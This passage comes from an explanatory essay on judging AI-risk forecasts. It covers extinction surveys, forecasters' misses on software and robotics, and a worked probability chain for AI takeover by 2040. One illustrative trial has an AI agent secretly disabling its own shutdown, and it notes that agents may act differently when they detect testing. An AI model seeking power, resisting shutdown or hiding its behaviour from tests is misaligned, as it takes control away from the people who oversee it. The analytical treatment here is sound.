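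The AI Impacts survey is newer and larger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 wording, which asked for the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

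This question is close to one about takeover, but it has no deadline, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast for 2030 or even 2100. It also covers more than takeover. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, the outcome would count even though the AI had followed orders.

The result also depends heavily on who is asked. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question, and its average estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Asking language models instead does little to solve this problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 of them. Their answer matches the latest human median, but they learned from text that people wrote, some of it presumably about earlier surveys, so the match adds very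 little evidence.

For the years to 2030, the largest recent study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" here includes a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to the other surveys. Even with practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%. They included inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and the centralisation of power, none of which requires AI to take control.

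Several well-known researchers gave estimates in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who described a gradual failure in 2019, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers can't score Christiano's forecast for accuracy, because "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%.

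No survey of this size seems to cover the second question, whether people will keep authority. It would be fairly easy to write a forecasting question about this whose outcome people could check. For example, a panel could estimate the chance that, before 2031, an AI company or a government orders a deployed system shut down but fails to stop it within a week.

### Too slow on software, too fast on machines

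Forecasters have underestimated AI on software tests several times. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than the median expert expected.

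This miss is smaller than it looks because, according to a reader's comment under the post, the set contained only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved five, where the forecast implied about two. A model that typically solves 14% of such problems would solve five or more of the 15 about one time in 20, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that had reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have answers so far. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four tests, and experts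 had given 24.6%. One of those tests was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely and AI achieved in July 2025.

The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about machines that factories have to build. Superforecasters expected devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the devices captured only 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group predicted.

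Company promises about cars and robots have also failed in this direction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 came true. In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company's robotaxi fleet in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. By November, the plan was to double the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60 cars.

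Brooks also cites the head of a humanoid robot company who expects 10% of US households to have such a robot by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. 1X hopes to be able to make 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. Making 13 million would take about 43 companies with that capacity, each running at full output for three years.

Software doesn't always arrive earlier than forecast, or hardware later. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, and Brooks admits that he didn't foresee this growth. Test scores are also easier to improve than performance at work, so a forecaster who expected too little of AI on a programming test could still be right about how much code review a company will need.

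Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose extinction forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the combined forecasts still didn't beat trend extension.

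### Does a remotely assisted taxi count as driverless?

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many give a "no earlier than" year. For example, he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2032 that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points.

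Waymo now appears to offer this in San Francisco. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that its service "looks and feels like" what he had described, arriving eight years early, but that it had humans in the loop. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing", meaning that people think a company has delivered the promised technology when it has delivered something less. He thinks level 4 on the car industry's scale means that a car never needs a person's help, even remotely.

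Brooks's prediction still stands if a taxi that gets remote help doesn't count as driverless, but it was wrong by about eight years if an empty driver's seat is enough. He has a good argument for the stricter definition, because executives in 2017 were promising cars that would drive themselves, and people understood this to mean no remote helpers. But passengers and taxi drivers may care much more about whether anyone is in the driver's seat.

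In July 2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* relaxed the rule for another prediction, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. It counts remotely assisted cars and declares him right 18 months early. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned to have ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. By November it was already in 15 cities, so it would need to grow only 3.3 times. Brooks will probably still be right, but he relaxed the rule for a prediction that is likely to hold anyway, and counting remotely assisted cars would make his prediction for 2032 wrong.

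A yes-or-no score doesn't show how often people help, which matters most here. A fairer method would score the share of rides that a car completes without help from a person. Brooks writes that remote staff are believed to step in every few miles. That would make his strict reading reasonable, but he doesn't say who believes it, and Waymo doesn't publish the rate.

"No earlier than" predictions also favour the sceptic. Someone who predicted that nothing interesting would happen before 2100 would score well in most years. Brooks partly corrects for this by admitting where he was too hopeful. For instance, he predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 they were still under 8.5%. His prediction is safe, but anyone who read 2027 as his best guess would have been far too optimistic.

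### Five questions for any forecast

A reader who comes across a new forecast can ask:

1. What exactly has to happen, by when, and who decides whether it has?
2. What does the forecaster assume about everything else, such as wars, new laws or a pause in AI training?
3. How have the forecaster's earlier predictions about the same kind of thing turned out?
4. What does the forecaster gain if people believe it?
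5. What evidence would change the forecast, and by how much?

Few published forecasts answer the second and fifth questions. In a 2025 pilot described in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration*, METR and FRI asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, given several hypothetical test results. These forecasts are useful because readers can look up the matching one when a real result arrives. In 2023, FRI also tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk by bringing together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*).

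The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made one of the fastest forecasts of 2026. In September he told the BBC it would not be unreasonable to put the risk of AI killing everyone in the next ten years at 10%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He gave a clear outcome and deadline but apparently no conditions, though the chance presumably depends on whether companies slow down. His best-known earlier forecast, that hospitals should stop training radiologists, was much too fast, but it was about how quickly people would adopt a technology rather than what it might do to them. He left Google in 2023, so he has less at stake commercially than an employee of an AI company.

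On the fifth question, Hinton named routes to disaster, such as new viruses and cyberattacks, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". So his 10% is best read as an expert's refusal to call the risk negligible, and he might have accepted 5% or 20% instead. His forecast is a good reason to examine the evidence about each route, but the figure is too rough to use in a calculation.

For comparison, Brooks forecasts slow progress in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. The forecast has a clear date but will be hard to judge, because he allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. His record on robots is good, and he has built them for decades. His current company, Robust AI, sells mobile robots for warehouses and factories, so he may gain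 if buyers lose faith in humanoids.

He explains much more clearly than Hinton what would change his mind. He says the makers haven't shown a robot hand that can grasp something it can't see, or hold several small objects and move them about at once. If a robot on sale could find the keys at the bottom of a full bag nine times out of ten, that would be strong evidence against his forecast. Figure's test in 30 homes is a step in that direction, but folding towels is much easier than finding the keys. His forecast deserves considerable trust up to 2030 and less after that, because faster AI research could speed up robot design in ways his experience doesn't cover.

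These two forecasts hardly conflict. A virus can spread without dexterous robots, and most of the routes Hinton named rely on computers, laboratories and conversations. Poor robot hands would mainly be a problem for an AI that needed to keep power stations running after people were gone.

### A takeover estimate in four steps

An overall estimate such as 10% doesn't show where two people disagree. Splitting it into steps can. Suppose the question is whether AI takes over by 2040 through systems that act against people's wishes. Four things have to happen, and each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

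chance of takeover = capability × goals × access × failure to stop it

All the inputs here are invented, to show the method:

| Step | Sceptic | Worried person | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to take over | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Such AI tries to gain power against people's wishes | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| It has, or gets, enough access to succeed | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
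| People fail to stop it in time | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Takeover by 2040 | 0.18% | 16.8% | 93 |

The two people differ by at most a factor of five on any single step, yet their final estimates differ 93-fold. In a chain like this, the most important input is the one on which people differ by the largest ratio, which for this pair is goals. If the sceptic took the worried person's figure for goals and kept the rest, the estimate would rise from 0.18% to 0.9%. Taking the worried person's figure for capability instead would raise it only to 0.48%. Most forecasts are about the date of AGI, which matters less to this pair's disagreement than goals do.

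People who use this method often estimate each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened, which makes the answer too low. By the fourth step, the AI is very capable, is working against people and already has wide access, so the chance of failing to stop it could be far higher than 20%, even if companies can stop most misbehaving agents. Adding steps makes the error worse, since even ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. The chain also leaves out other routes, such as a gradual loss of control through systems that do as they are told.

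### Updating on one trial

New evidence should change a particular input. Suppose researchers run a trial in which a capable AI agent could secretly disable its own shutdown. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that agents like this will seek power against people's wishes. The sceptic expects the agent to disable the shutdown 60% of the time if such agents will seek power in this way, and 10% of the time if they won't.

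If the agent does it, Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

The sceptic's figure for goals rises from 10% to 40%, and the estimate for takeover rises from 0.18% to 0.72%. If the agent leaves the shutdown alone, the figure for goals falls to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.85 = 4.7%

and the estimate for takeover falls to about 0.08%.

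The reassuring result is much weaker evidence if the agent can tell it is being tested. If an agent that wanted power would then not interfere with the shutdown 85% of the time, compared with 90% for a harmless agent, seeing this behaviour lowers the sceptic's estimate only from 10% to 9.5%. Better tests may therefore do more to settle the argument than another survey of dates.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is weaker evidence about goals than such a trial would be, because agents with no long-term aims might have done the same. It should arguably change the figure for access more than the figure for goals.

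### Acting on a small probability

Even a forecast as low as the sceptic's 0.18% isn't enough to decide whether to take precautions. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of takeover by a tenth, which by the sceptic's forecast is 0.018 percentage points. If takeover killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the precaution would save about 1.4 million lives on average, more than die on the world's roads in a year. By the worried person's forecast, it would save over 130 million.

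This kind of calculation can easily go wrong, because a tiny invented probability multiplied by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost any expense. The precaution's cost and other benefits are usually much better known than the chance of takeover, so it makes sense to start with them. Even someone who thought takeover impossible would have reason to buy monitoring that detects a misbehaving agent within an hour instead of nine days, because it would also limit ordinary break-ins.

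Whether to slow AI development worldwide for ten years is a much harder decision. Governments would need strong powers to enforce the delay, and if AI would otherwise speed up medical research, some patients would die waiting for treatments. The worried person could accept these drawbacks and the sceptic could reasonably refuse them, so their different estimates of the risk matter here. Even a high estimate wouldn't be enough to justify a slowdown, because a slowdown might not reduce the risk at all if the least careful companies ignored it.
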